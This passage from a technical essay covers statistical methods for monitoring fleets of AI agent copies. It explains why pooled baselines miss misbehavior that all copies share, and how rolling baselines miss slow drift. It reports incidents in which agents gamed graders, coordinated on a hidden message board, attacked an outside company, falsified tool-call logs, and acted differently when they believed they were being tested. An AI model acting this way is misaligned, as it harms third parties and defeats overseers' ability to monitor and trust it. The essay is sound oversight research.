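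HC = max over α of √n × (F(α) − α)/√(α(1 − α)).

Here n is the number of siblings and F(α) is the fraction with a p-value of α or less. The denominator makes excesses at different levels comparable. Because the test searches many levels, it needs a higher alarm threshold than a count at one level.

The statistician Yuri Ingster had already worked out when detection is possible at all. Suppose n^(1 − β) of the n siblings misbehave, with β between 1/2 and 1, and their scores rise by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. In a very large fleet, no test can reliably detect this if r is below

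- β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4,
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is larger.

Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism detects it whenever r is above this boundary, even if the operator doesn't know β or r. A test that uses only the highest score does equally well when β is at least 3/4, which in a fleet of 10,000 means at most 10 bad siblings. With more bad siblings, it needs a larger shift than higher criticism does. For 40 out of 10,000, the boundary is at about 1.4 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.6 for the highest score. Fisher's method fails throughout this range. These results describe what happens as fleets grow without limit, and Donoho and Jin acknowledge that a test close to the boundary may need an enormous sample, so the operator of a real fleet should estimate a test's power by simulation.

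In smaller fleets, a single very low p-value can produce a large higher criticism (HC) statistic by chance. One recommendation is therefore to ignore p-values below 1/n (1 in 1,000 in this example). A separate rule can flag individual instances whose p-values fall below that cutoff.

Higher criticism also needs accurate p-values. In the earlier example with 20 actions per run, an operator who ignored the differences between normal runs would expect 7 runs in 1,000 to have three or more suspicious-looking actions, but about 15 would, even if every sibling behaved well. The test would then signal misbehavior because the baseline was wrong.

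### Detecting a change while many siblings are running

Siblings may also start to misbehave partway through their runs, for example when several receive the same malicious message. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2013) addresses a similar problem, in which the readings from an unknown number of sensors in a set change at the same moment.

For every possible time of the change, their method adds up each sibling's scores since that time, measured in standard deviations from the normal mean. It divides the total by the square root of the number of scores and replaces a negative result with zero. Call this U. The method then combines the siblings as

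Σ ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2)),

where p₀ is a guess at the share of siblings affected. It raises an alarm when the largest sum over all possible times exceeds a threshold. The formula suppresses noise from siblings that haven't changed. If p₀ is 0.1, a sibling with U = 1 adds only 0.06 to the sum, while one with U = 4 adds 5.7. If p₀ is 1, they add 0.5 and 8, so the small random contributions from 90 or more normal siblings can obscure a real change in a few.

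Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams with shifts of one standard deviation. They set each threshold to give one false alarm in about 5,000 time steps.

| Streams affected | Average delay using the highest single stream | With p₀ = 0.1 | With p₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

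If 10 of 100 siblings change together, the method needs about seven actions from each, which is few enough to be useful even in a session of 25 tool calls. A wrong guess at p₀ usually hurts performance only slightly, and running two versions, one with a small p₀ and one with a large one, reduces the effect further.

However, the method makes the demanding assumptions that the normal mean and standard deviation are known and that all the affected siblings change at the same time. If the siblings read the malicious message at different points in their runs, a monitor can instead keep a separate CUSUM for each one and add up the totals. This was slower when the streams did change together, taking 9.6 steps instead of 6.7 with 10 streams affected.

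Because instances start and stop rather than running continuously like sensors, an operator could treat each customer or type of task as a stream and add one score whenever a run finishes. An alarm would usually come too late for the first affected instances, but it could protect later ones.

### Siblings that are not independent

The calculations so far for pooled tests assume that siblings' scores are independent. But a slow tool, a busy server or an unusually hard batch of tasks can raise many scores at once without any misbehavior. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from such common causes. It is also the correlation between any two siblings' scores.

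Averaging removes most of the variation that is specific to each run, but none of the variation that all the runs share. The variance of the average is therefore larger than for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average. With 1,000 siblings and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 10.99, so the fleet is equivalent to about 91 independent runs. The standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.105, which is more than the 0.1 that the 100 bad siblings add to the average, and the test's power falls from 93% to about 24%.

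| Intraclass correlation | 1,000 runs count as | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if the operator ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 93% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 72% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 24% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 11% | 41% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice when comparing individual runs, and larger correlations are plausible. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of repeated tasks, attempts at the same task had a correlation of about 0.4, so 400 attempts counted as only 47 independent ones.

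Adding more siblings hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, an unlimited number of siblings would raise the power only from 24% to 26%. Dividing the fleet can help if the common causes affect only part of it. Suppose the siblings work in 20 groups of 50, each with its own servers and tools, and scores are correlated only within groups. The 1,000 runs are then equivalent to 671 independent runs, and the power is about 83%.

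The operator can estimate the correlation from how much the fleet's average varied from day to day when nothing was wrong. With 1,000 independent siblings a day, the daily average should have a standard deviation of about 0.032. If it is 0.105 instead, the correlation is about 0.01. The estimate requires many days of data, and any misbehavior on those days will make it too high.

Common causes disturb the other tests less. A comparison of one sibling with the rest is unaffected if every score rises equally. For a test that counts scores above 2.5, a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the false-alarm rate, from about 2.5% to between 5% and 6%, while the rate for an uncorrected test on the average rises sixfold. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites some of the versions of higher criticism that statisticians have developed for correlated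 data.

### The average needs an outside baseline

The test on the fleet average works only if the operator gets the expected average from a source other than the siblings. If the operator subtracts the pool's own mean from every score, the results always add up to zero, no matter how many siblings misbehave.

When misbehavior raises 100 of the 1,000 pooled scores by one standard deviation, the upper tail of their distribution becomes slightly longer. A test for this asymmetry would have only about 20% power, compared with 93% for a test of the average, and it would work only if normal scores are known to be symmetric.

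An outside baseline, for example from reviewed earlier runs, also has some error. If the operator estimates the normal average from 3,500 independent runs, the power of the test falls from 93% to about 87%, and with only 1,000 runs it falls to about 72%. But without an outside baseline, the operator could not detect an equal rise in all 1,000 scores, because it would change neither the differences between siblings nor the shape of the distribution.

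## When all copies misbehave in the same way

Simple algebra shows why a pooled baseline misses an equal rise in every sibling's score, and how quickly comparison with the baseline weakens when only some siblings misbehave.

### The common part cancels

Write the score of sibling i as

X_i = μ + C + D_i + E_i.

Here μ is the normal average, and C is the *common part*, which raises every sibling's score by the same amount. D_i is the *instance part*, which is specific to sibling i, and E_i is random noise. D_i is large for the agent that leaks a password, while C is large for the hundred agents that all rewrite tests. A slow tool that makes every agent retry also raises C.

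The siblings' average is μ + C + D̄ + Ē, where the bars mark averages over all siblings. Subtracting it from one sibling's score leaves

X_i − X̄ = (D_i − D̄) + (E_i − Ē).

If misbehavior raises every copy's score by the same amount C, subtracting the average score cancels C, whatever its size. Using the median or leaving the suspect copy out of the average doesn't help, because those baselines also rise by C.

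When each copy is compared with the average of its siblings, the alarm rate stays at the false-alarm rate, however bad the shared misbehavior is. Suppose misbehavior raises each of 1,000 siblings' scores by three standard deviations, and the alarm threshold is 3.72 standard deviations, which gives 1 false alarm in 10,000. About 236 siblings would exceed the threshold if their scores were measured from a fixed baseline. If the scores are measured from the siblings' own average, the expected number is 0.1, the same as when nothing is wrong.

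Misbehavior rarely raises every score equally. One agent may rewrite a single test while another rewrites ten. These differences are part of D_i, so the monitor may flag the agent that rewrote the most. The operator would then investigate only that agent and consider the other ninety-nine normal.

A more sophisticated calculation on the same scores cannot recover C either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for panels of AI models that grade answers in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges grading a better answer. Disagreement between the judges reflects only their individual errors. Identifying the shared error requires an outside standard or an extra assumption about how the errors behave. Likewise, siblings' scores look the same after a harmless change common to all of them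 as after a harmful one of equal size.

### When only some siblings misbehave

Suppose a share p of a large fleet misbehaves, and this raises their scores by δ standard deviations. The fleet's average rises by pδ, so a misbehaving sibling is on average only (1 − p)δ above it. Mixing two groups also widens the spread of the scores. In units of that wider spread, the average gap is

(1 − p)δ / √(1 + p(1 − p)δ²).

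The table shows the result for δ = 3 and the chance that a misbehaving sibling exceeds the pool's average by more than three of the pool's standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, that chance would be 50% in every row.

| Share of siblings misbehaving | Average gap | Chance of a flag for each one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a very large fleet | 3.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 23% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.13% |
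| 60% | 0.7 | 0.002% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.13% |

At 30%, the chance of a flag has fallen to the rule's ordinary false-alarm rate. At 60%, it is even lower because the mixture of good and bad scores widens the spread.

The median and the robust spread are more reliable, but only while the misbehaving siblings are a minority. If 90% misbehave, a rule that flags scores more than three robust spreads above or below the median flags about 29% of the well-behaved siblings and fewer than 0.1% of the misbehaving ones. If the rule flags only high scores, it flags almost none of the siblings.

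A plot of the scores can help in the middle of this range. When half the siblings misbehave and δ is 3, the plot has two humps, so the operator can see two groups but can't tell which one is misbehaving. When all the siblings misbehave, the plot has one hump again.

Comparing groups has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope's "density-difference signal is attenuated" when all copies misbehave in the same way. Their comparison on ImpossibleBench worked because only one of the two groups had impossible tasks. An operator who suspects a shared cause should look for a comparison group without that cause.

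### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of shared misbehavior took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit specified weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

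For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate how agents had behaved. They report that late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a software service they all used, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

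Many of the messages were about ways to trick the program that scored the test. The agents turned to Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn there how the scoring worked. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and others reproduced it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in total.

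Many of the runs stopped at the same time early on July 12, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until July 20, although it had received alerts about related activity before the attack.

The investigators also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In effect, it judged its own behavior against a pooled baseline. Another agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out, which was unusual.

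These figures are approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read and classify about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and they warn that the agents made errors.

### The verdict depends on the pool

Whether an attacking agent looks unusual depends on the agents in the comparison. The investigators did not publish the exact size of the fleet, so suppose it was 30,000 agents and that joining the attack raised an agent's monitor score by three standard deviations. The formula above then gives very different results for the same agent, depending on the comparison group.

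| Compared with | Share that joined the attack | Average gap of an attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet of 30,000 | 2% | 2.7 |
| The 1,200 agents that used the board | 58% | 0.7 |
| The 533 agents already on the board | Over 90% | About 0.2 or less |

The behavior is rare in the whole fleet and normal on the board.

Some methods for making comparisons fairer would choose the wrong pool here. Peer group analysis, for example, would compare an agent that had spent a day on the message board mainly with others that had done the same. The operator can choose a safer pool using facts fixed before the run starts, such as the model, prompt and task type.

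The operator can also compare each agent with several pools. An agent that looks normal among its closest peers but unusual in the whole fleet may have an unusual job, or it may belong to a group that is misbehaving together. Reading a few of the group's logs should usually be enough to tell which.

### Why copies misbehave together

Shared weights are the most basic cause, because every instance inherits whatever habits training has reinforced. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for the result. Reviews of the models' reasoning showed that this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

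Copies with the same habits can come up with the same idea independently. On July 9, one agent on the message board created a personal mailbox for replies. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own. The researchers suggest the agents may have shared an implicit context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

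Many instances also share the same prompt and the software around the model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the prompt and software of its coding product, Codex. The test prompts had been more generic. A missing instruction can therefore raise C for the whole fleet, and adding it can lower C again.

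Shared infrastructure lets instances influence each other even when nobody intended it. The agents in the incident all used the same service for installing software, and many had used the same credentials for it. Such connections may be common. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public setups for testing agents. In one, they started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings and passed information from one to the other. Turning off the receiving environment's network access blocked the transfer. A similar attempt failed in a different setup that gave each environment its own network.

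Messages between agents can turn the instance part, D_i, into the common part, C. An agent that discovers a way to cheat is at first the only one with a large D_i. If it posts the method and the other agents use it, C rises and the difference between that agent and the others disappears.

Weights and prompts affect every run from the first step, so the fleet may never have a well-behaved majority. Messages take time to spread, so comparing siblings has some chance of working early on. All of these causes also correlate siblings' scores, which reduces the fleet's effective sample size.

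### Adjusting for difficulty can excuse misbehavior

Impossible tasks were another shared cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

An operator might reasonably want to adjust for this, as the risk-adjusted chart for surgeons does for patients' health. Suppose a fleet of 30,000 agents was spread evenly over the tasks, and 1,200 of them used the board, 93% of whom had never-solved tasks. About 17% of the agents with never-solved tasks would then have used the board, compared with 0.4% of the others. An adjustment fitted to these runs would predict about 17 board users among every 100 agents with never-solved tasks, so finding that many would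 not raise an alarm.

A hard task gives a well-behaved agent reason to retry more often, but no reason to attack another company. The operator should adjust the rate of a behavior for task difficulty only as far as difficulty affects that rate in well-behaved agents, which requires data from reviewed runs. For forbidden actions, the unadjusted rate is more informative.

The operator can even use the difficulty figures to help expose the misbehavior. If the operator compares agents on never-solved tasks with the rest, without adjusting for difficulty, the difference between 17% and 0.4% is obvious.

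Adjusting for run length carries the same risk. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. An operator who compared them only with agents on similar budgets would treat some of that increase as normal.

Past success is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, well above the 22% that no model had solved, so some earlier successes may have come from unintended shortcuts. A task that agents passed by cheating looks easy in the record, and an adjustment based on that record would underestimate its difficulty.

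### Other models can share the same blind spot

Using a different AI model as the judge helps only if the judge and the agents make different mistakes. The evidence suggests that different models' mistakes are far from independent, though most of it concerns wrong answers and wrong grades rather than misbehavior by agents.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantial, especially between models that were related or both accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

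Adding more judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation in its main panel, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

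The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and estimates that on open-ended questions, the correlation understates this by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. One set of science questions included some that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, but almost none that every model got wrong when the questions were multiple choice.

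A judge from a different model family is not necessarily much better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

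Their experiments with 15 models gave a similar result. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and only slightly lower, 8.9%, for pairs from different families. With another method, this rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. An operator choosing a second model should therefore probably give more weight to its accuracy than to its maker.

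Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

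If the operator's outside standard is a single stronger judge, that judge's random errors look like an error shared by all the judges being measured. Afrin and Shihab propose using two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact automatic test and a separate AI judge.

A single common part also doesn't fully describe real errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes a method that assumes one common factor, and every real panel of judges in its tests failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors shared by most judges from errors concentrated in a smaller group. Siblings' errors probably have several common parts too, for example one for the model and one for each type of task. Subtracting the fleet's average removes the part that comes from the model but leaves most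 of a part that affects only one small group, so the operator can still find that group by comparing it with the rest.

### Catching contagion early

One reply is that shared misbehavior may start with only a few instances. If so, the first ones should stand out from the others, and the operator can act before the behavior becomes normal.

The incident partly supports this. The main board had 53 participants three hours after the first message and 76 after six hours, which is less than 1% of even a fleet of 10,000. More than two days passed between the first message and the discovery that set off the main attack on July 11. The attack spread much faster, and the number of participants rose sharply within about two hours of that discovery.

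An alarm could be useful in such a period. Suppose ten agents in a fleet of 30,000 have started to misbehave, and their scores are three standard deviations higher than normal. If the threshold gives one false alarm per 10,000 agents, the monitor flags at least one of the ten about 93% of the time. It also raises about three false alarms, so a reviewer would read only five or six logs on average. This assumes that the monitor scores the relevant behavior and that someone reads the logs within hours.

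Wu and colleagues offer more general evidence that first deviations can be rare even when other agents readily copy them. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, and tested four model setups. On normal tasks, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of scenarios. When the researchers gave agents a record of unsafe work already in progress and told them to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked directly for the same harmful result.

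These results are weaker evidence about how often misbehavior starts. With 20 scenarios, even zero harmful actions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Also, a modified AI model wrote the unsafe records, and the researchers inserted them. Wu and colleagues say they have not shown agents infecting one another in a natural chain.

There are also signs that the July incident did not begin with one isolated deviation. A different group of agents had set up a smaller message board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI says the research model was trained during a period when agents were already using an unintended message board. Many instances may therefore have been ready to do the same whenever they met an impossible task. If such a habit appears in most of a fleet at once, there is no early minority to detect.

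An operator who expects contagion can save the siblings' scores before it starts and compare later agents with them, but it may be hard to tell when it started. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes through the same service since May, so a baseline saved in June could already have included this behavior.

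## Checks that do not depend on how the fleet behaves

If all the instances in a fleet may already misbehave in the same way, the operator needs a fixed reference. This can be a written rule, a baseline frozen at an earlier date, a test task with known correct conduct, a human audit of randomly chosen runs, or a comparison with a model from another family. Each can expose misbehavior common to every instance, but each has its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

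### Written rules on forbidden acts

A written rule prohibits a specific act, such as editing a test file or connecting to an address outside an approved list. A program checks every log entry against the rule, which takes almost no compute. Most of the work is in writing the rules and keeping the exceptions up to date.

Each agent should be told the limits that its monitor enforces. After Claude models attacked real systems during evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. The monitor should end any run that violates that scope. The paper also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The Claude models had been told they had no internet access, which was false. An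 instruction not to use it would have applied even with the wrong network settings.

Instructions alone may not be enough to keep agents within limits. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only one specified weakness in the target software, but discussed this limit extensively and put enormous effort into getting around it.

Whoever writes a rule also has to foresee the misbehavior. OpenAI's agents first built a message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any vulnerability. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed those credentials, agents began putting messages in folder names. A rule against using stolen passwords would have caught neither method. Decoys can cover part of this gap, and OpenAI is adding some to its research systems. An operator can leave a password where no task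 requires an agent to look, and any use of it is strong evidence of misbehavior, however the agent found it.

Rules also depend on accurate logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so those transcripts did not match what the machine had done. The cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. An operator should still apply the rules to records that the agent's machine cannot change, such as the logs of a separate network gateway.

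### A baseline frozen from an audited period

Some behavior is acceptable in moderation, so the operator needs to know its normal rate rather than ban it. To find that rate, the operator chooses an earlier period and has people review a sample of runs from it, which takes most of the effort. The operator then stores the resulting baseline permanently.

The period has to come before the misbehavior. In OpenAI's case, even early May might have been too late, because the company dates the first file an agent left in the shared software service to April 20.

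The tasks may also have changed since the baseline period. An operator can separate this effect from a change in the agents by running an audited older model version on a small share of today's tasks. Harder tasks should affect both versions, while a change in the agents should affect only the new one. The comparison is slow. If 5% of 1,000 daily runs use the old version, telling a 2% rate of flagged runs from a 1% rate at three standard errors takes about 19 days. The comparison also requires keeping the two versions from exchanging messages, and it cannot reveal a fault that both have.

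### A chart over successive runs

Once the operator has a baseline rate, each finished run can become one observation on a control chart. The monitor either flagged the run at least once or it did not. The history belongs to the deployment, so it keeps growing even though every instance is short-lived. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes this kind of monitoring as an alarm time,

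τ = the first t at which W_t > b,

where W_t is a statistic calculated from all the observations so far. The operator chooses the threshold b to limit false alarms under a reference regime, which here is the frozen baseline.

Suppose a deployment completes 1,000 runs a day and the monitor normally flags 1% of them. The standard error of the daily rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points, so a rise to 2% is about 3.2 standard errors. An alarm set at three standard errors above the normal rate goes off when at least 20 runs are flagged in a day. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm has about a 53% chance of going off on a given day and about a 90% chance of going off at least once in three days. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once in 300 days.

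Smaller increases take longer to detect. At 1.3%, the daily chart needs more than three weeks on average, while a CUSUM of the daily rates needs about nine days. Detection is also slower in small deployments, because one that completes five runs a day takes 200 days to collect 1,000 observations.

The chart can detect shared misbehavior even with a weak monitor. If all the agents begin rewriting tests and the monitor detects this in only one run in twenty, the share of flagged runs still rises from 1% to about 6%. That is an increase of nearly 16 standard errors, so the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

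But daily rates can vary for harmless reasons. If runs on the same day have an intraclass correlation of only 0.001, the rise to 2% is about 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.2. An error in the frozen baseline also skews every later day's comparison in the same direction. An estimate from 3,500 runs could easily put the normal rate at 0.83% instead of 1%. The alarm level would then fall from 20 flagged runs to 17, and false alarms would come every five or six weeks.

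A single chart for the whole deployment can also miss a problem in one type of task. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in the quality of an AI product's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of the three sampling rates he tried, while a monitor with a separate test for each topic detected it. The drawback of separate charts is that the operator must divide the allowed false alarms among them.

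### When the scoring model changes

A frozen baseline is useful only if the monitor still scores the same way. Many operators use an AI model hosted by another company as the monitor, and an update to that model can raise or lower every score even when the agents have not changed.

Li's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have already labeled. For agents, these could be old run logs. The procedure is as follows:

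1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors, and the operator records the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals.
3. A sequential test checks whether the gap has changed. Like the one-sided version of Wald's test, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks.
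4. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterward, the operator attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, an alarm from the main monitor points to the product.

The anchors never change, so worse agents cannot change the anchors' scores. Li tested the method on ratings of AI-written text. It detected a switch from one Gemini version to another in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the product. When he made the judge's instructions stricter, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials. Retesting recent scores at the 5% level after every new observation, a common practice, gave a false alarm in 75% of sequences in which nothing had changed.

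If the judge and the agents change at about the same time, the method is designed to attribute the difference to the judge. An operator should therefore avoid upgrading both together.

### Rolling or frozen baselines

A *rolling baseline* uses only recent runs, such as those of the past week. AWS recommends one because normal behavior changes as agents mature, and a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous." A new tool or a new group of customers can change normal behavior in this way.

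A rolling baseline is poor at detecting slow drift. Suppose there are 1,000 runs a day, and the share that is flagged starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. The average of the previous seven days is always only 0.08 points below the current share.

| Day | Flagged runs | Distance above the seven-day baseline | Distance above the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.2 standard errors | 3.2 standard errors |
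| 100 | 3% | 0.2 standard errors | 6.4 standard errors |
| 200 | 5% | 0.1 standard errors | 12.7 standard errors |

A CUSUM would not help much with the rolling baseline, because a typical allowance of half a standard error exceeds the daily difference. Helm and colleagues, who chart groups of agents, prove more generally that under any rolling scheme of the type they study, a bad agent can shift the group's behavior by any amount up to a ceiling without detection if it moves slowly enough.

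The rate at which OpenAI's models probed surrounding computer systems rose during training. A rolling baseline would have compared each stage of training with a slightly earlier one in which the models were already doing some probing. An audited earlier model would have provided a better baseline, but someone would have had to measure the probing during training.

OpenAI's review of that training also found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A chart that counted every case equally would have looked normal even with a frozen baseline, so the operator should chart serious cases separately.

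It makes sense to keep both baselines, because the rolling one can detect sudden changes while behavior is legitimately changing, and the frozen one can show the total change. When the frozen baseline becomes outdated, the operator should review recent runs before replacing it and keep the original for comparison. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates of 0.25 percentage points each could raise the accepted rate from 1% to 4% without any single update looking serious. There is no reason to raise the accepted rate for forbidden acts.

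### Tasks with known correct conduct

An operator can also give agents tasks with a known correct response. For example, a coding agent might get a software test that it can't pass honestly. It should report the problem, so an agent that edits the test fails the check. If every copy tends to edit such tests, a single trial can reveal it. If only 5% of runs would include the edit, the operator needs 59 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

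*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a routine for repeating such tests on every new model version. The operator first defines which failures are unacceptable in each use of the model. The test tasks are grouped by type of risk. The operator runs each task several times and compares the results with preset thresholds. If the results cross a threshold, the operator changes the prompt or workflow, or returns to a fallback, and then tests again.

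Good tasks for testing agents are hard to write. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) presents tasks in which an agent might exceed its authority while using tools. An automated check accepted a task only if at least one trial run made all the required tool calls and at least two of eight runs overstepped at a planned point. When people examined 20 of the tasks, they judged that only 70% offered a feasible way to comply and only 70% had valid success criteria. With so small a sample, each true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If a task has no honest solution and the scoring does not reward stopping, an agent may fail because the task is flawed. The check also favors tasks on which agents overstep, so the failure rate does not measure how often they misbehave in ordinary work.

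The operator should check that the tasks can distinguish good models from bad ones. Anthropic did something similar when it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. However, such a test does not show whether the tasks would expose a model that misbehaves more carefully.

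Agents may also act differently when they think they are in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated and published the package on a real public site. Test tasks would make such an agent look worse than it is in ordinary work, and would make an agent that behaves well only in tests look better. Mixing test tasks with ordinary work makes them harder to recognize, but someone has to ensure that failing one can do no real damage.

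### Random human audits

In a random audit, the operator picks runs at random, regardless of their monitor scores, and people read the logs. If a share p of runs misbehaves and the auditors always recognize misbehavior, the chance that n audits find none is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so finding no misbehavior in 300 audits puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n audits that find none, the upper bound is approximately 3/n at the same confidence level.

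| Random audits without a problem | Upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 audits work as well for a million runs as for 10,000. One bad run among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If an audit takes 15 minutes, 300 take 75 hours.

Random audits are a poor way to find rare misbehavior. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of the six. Raising that chance to 95% would have required sampling about 55,000 runs.

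An audit of randomly chosen logs is most likely to encounter misbehavior that many copies share. If half the copies rewrite tests, five random logs will include an example 97% of the time, and if every copy does it, any single log will show it. The audit can still fail if the auditor doesn't recognize the behavior as wrong.

If auditors recognize only one case in five, and their misses are independent, 300 audits that find no problem bound the rate of misbehavior at 5% instead of 1%. But when instances share a misbehavior, the misses are unlikely to be independent. An auditor who regards searching the version history as routine, as the AI judge in the Hodoscope experiment did, will probably do so in all 300 logs, so reading more logs would add little. It may help more to ask someone who knows the task well, or to have auditors explain how the agent got its result instead of only looking for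 violations.

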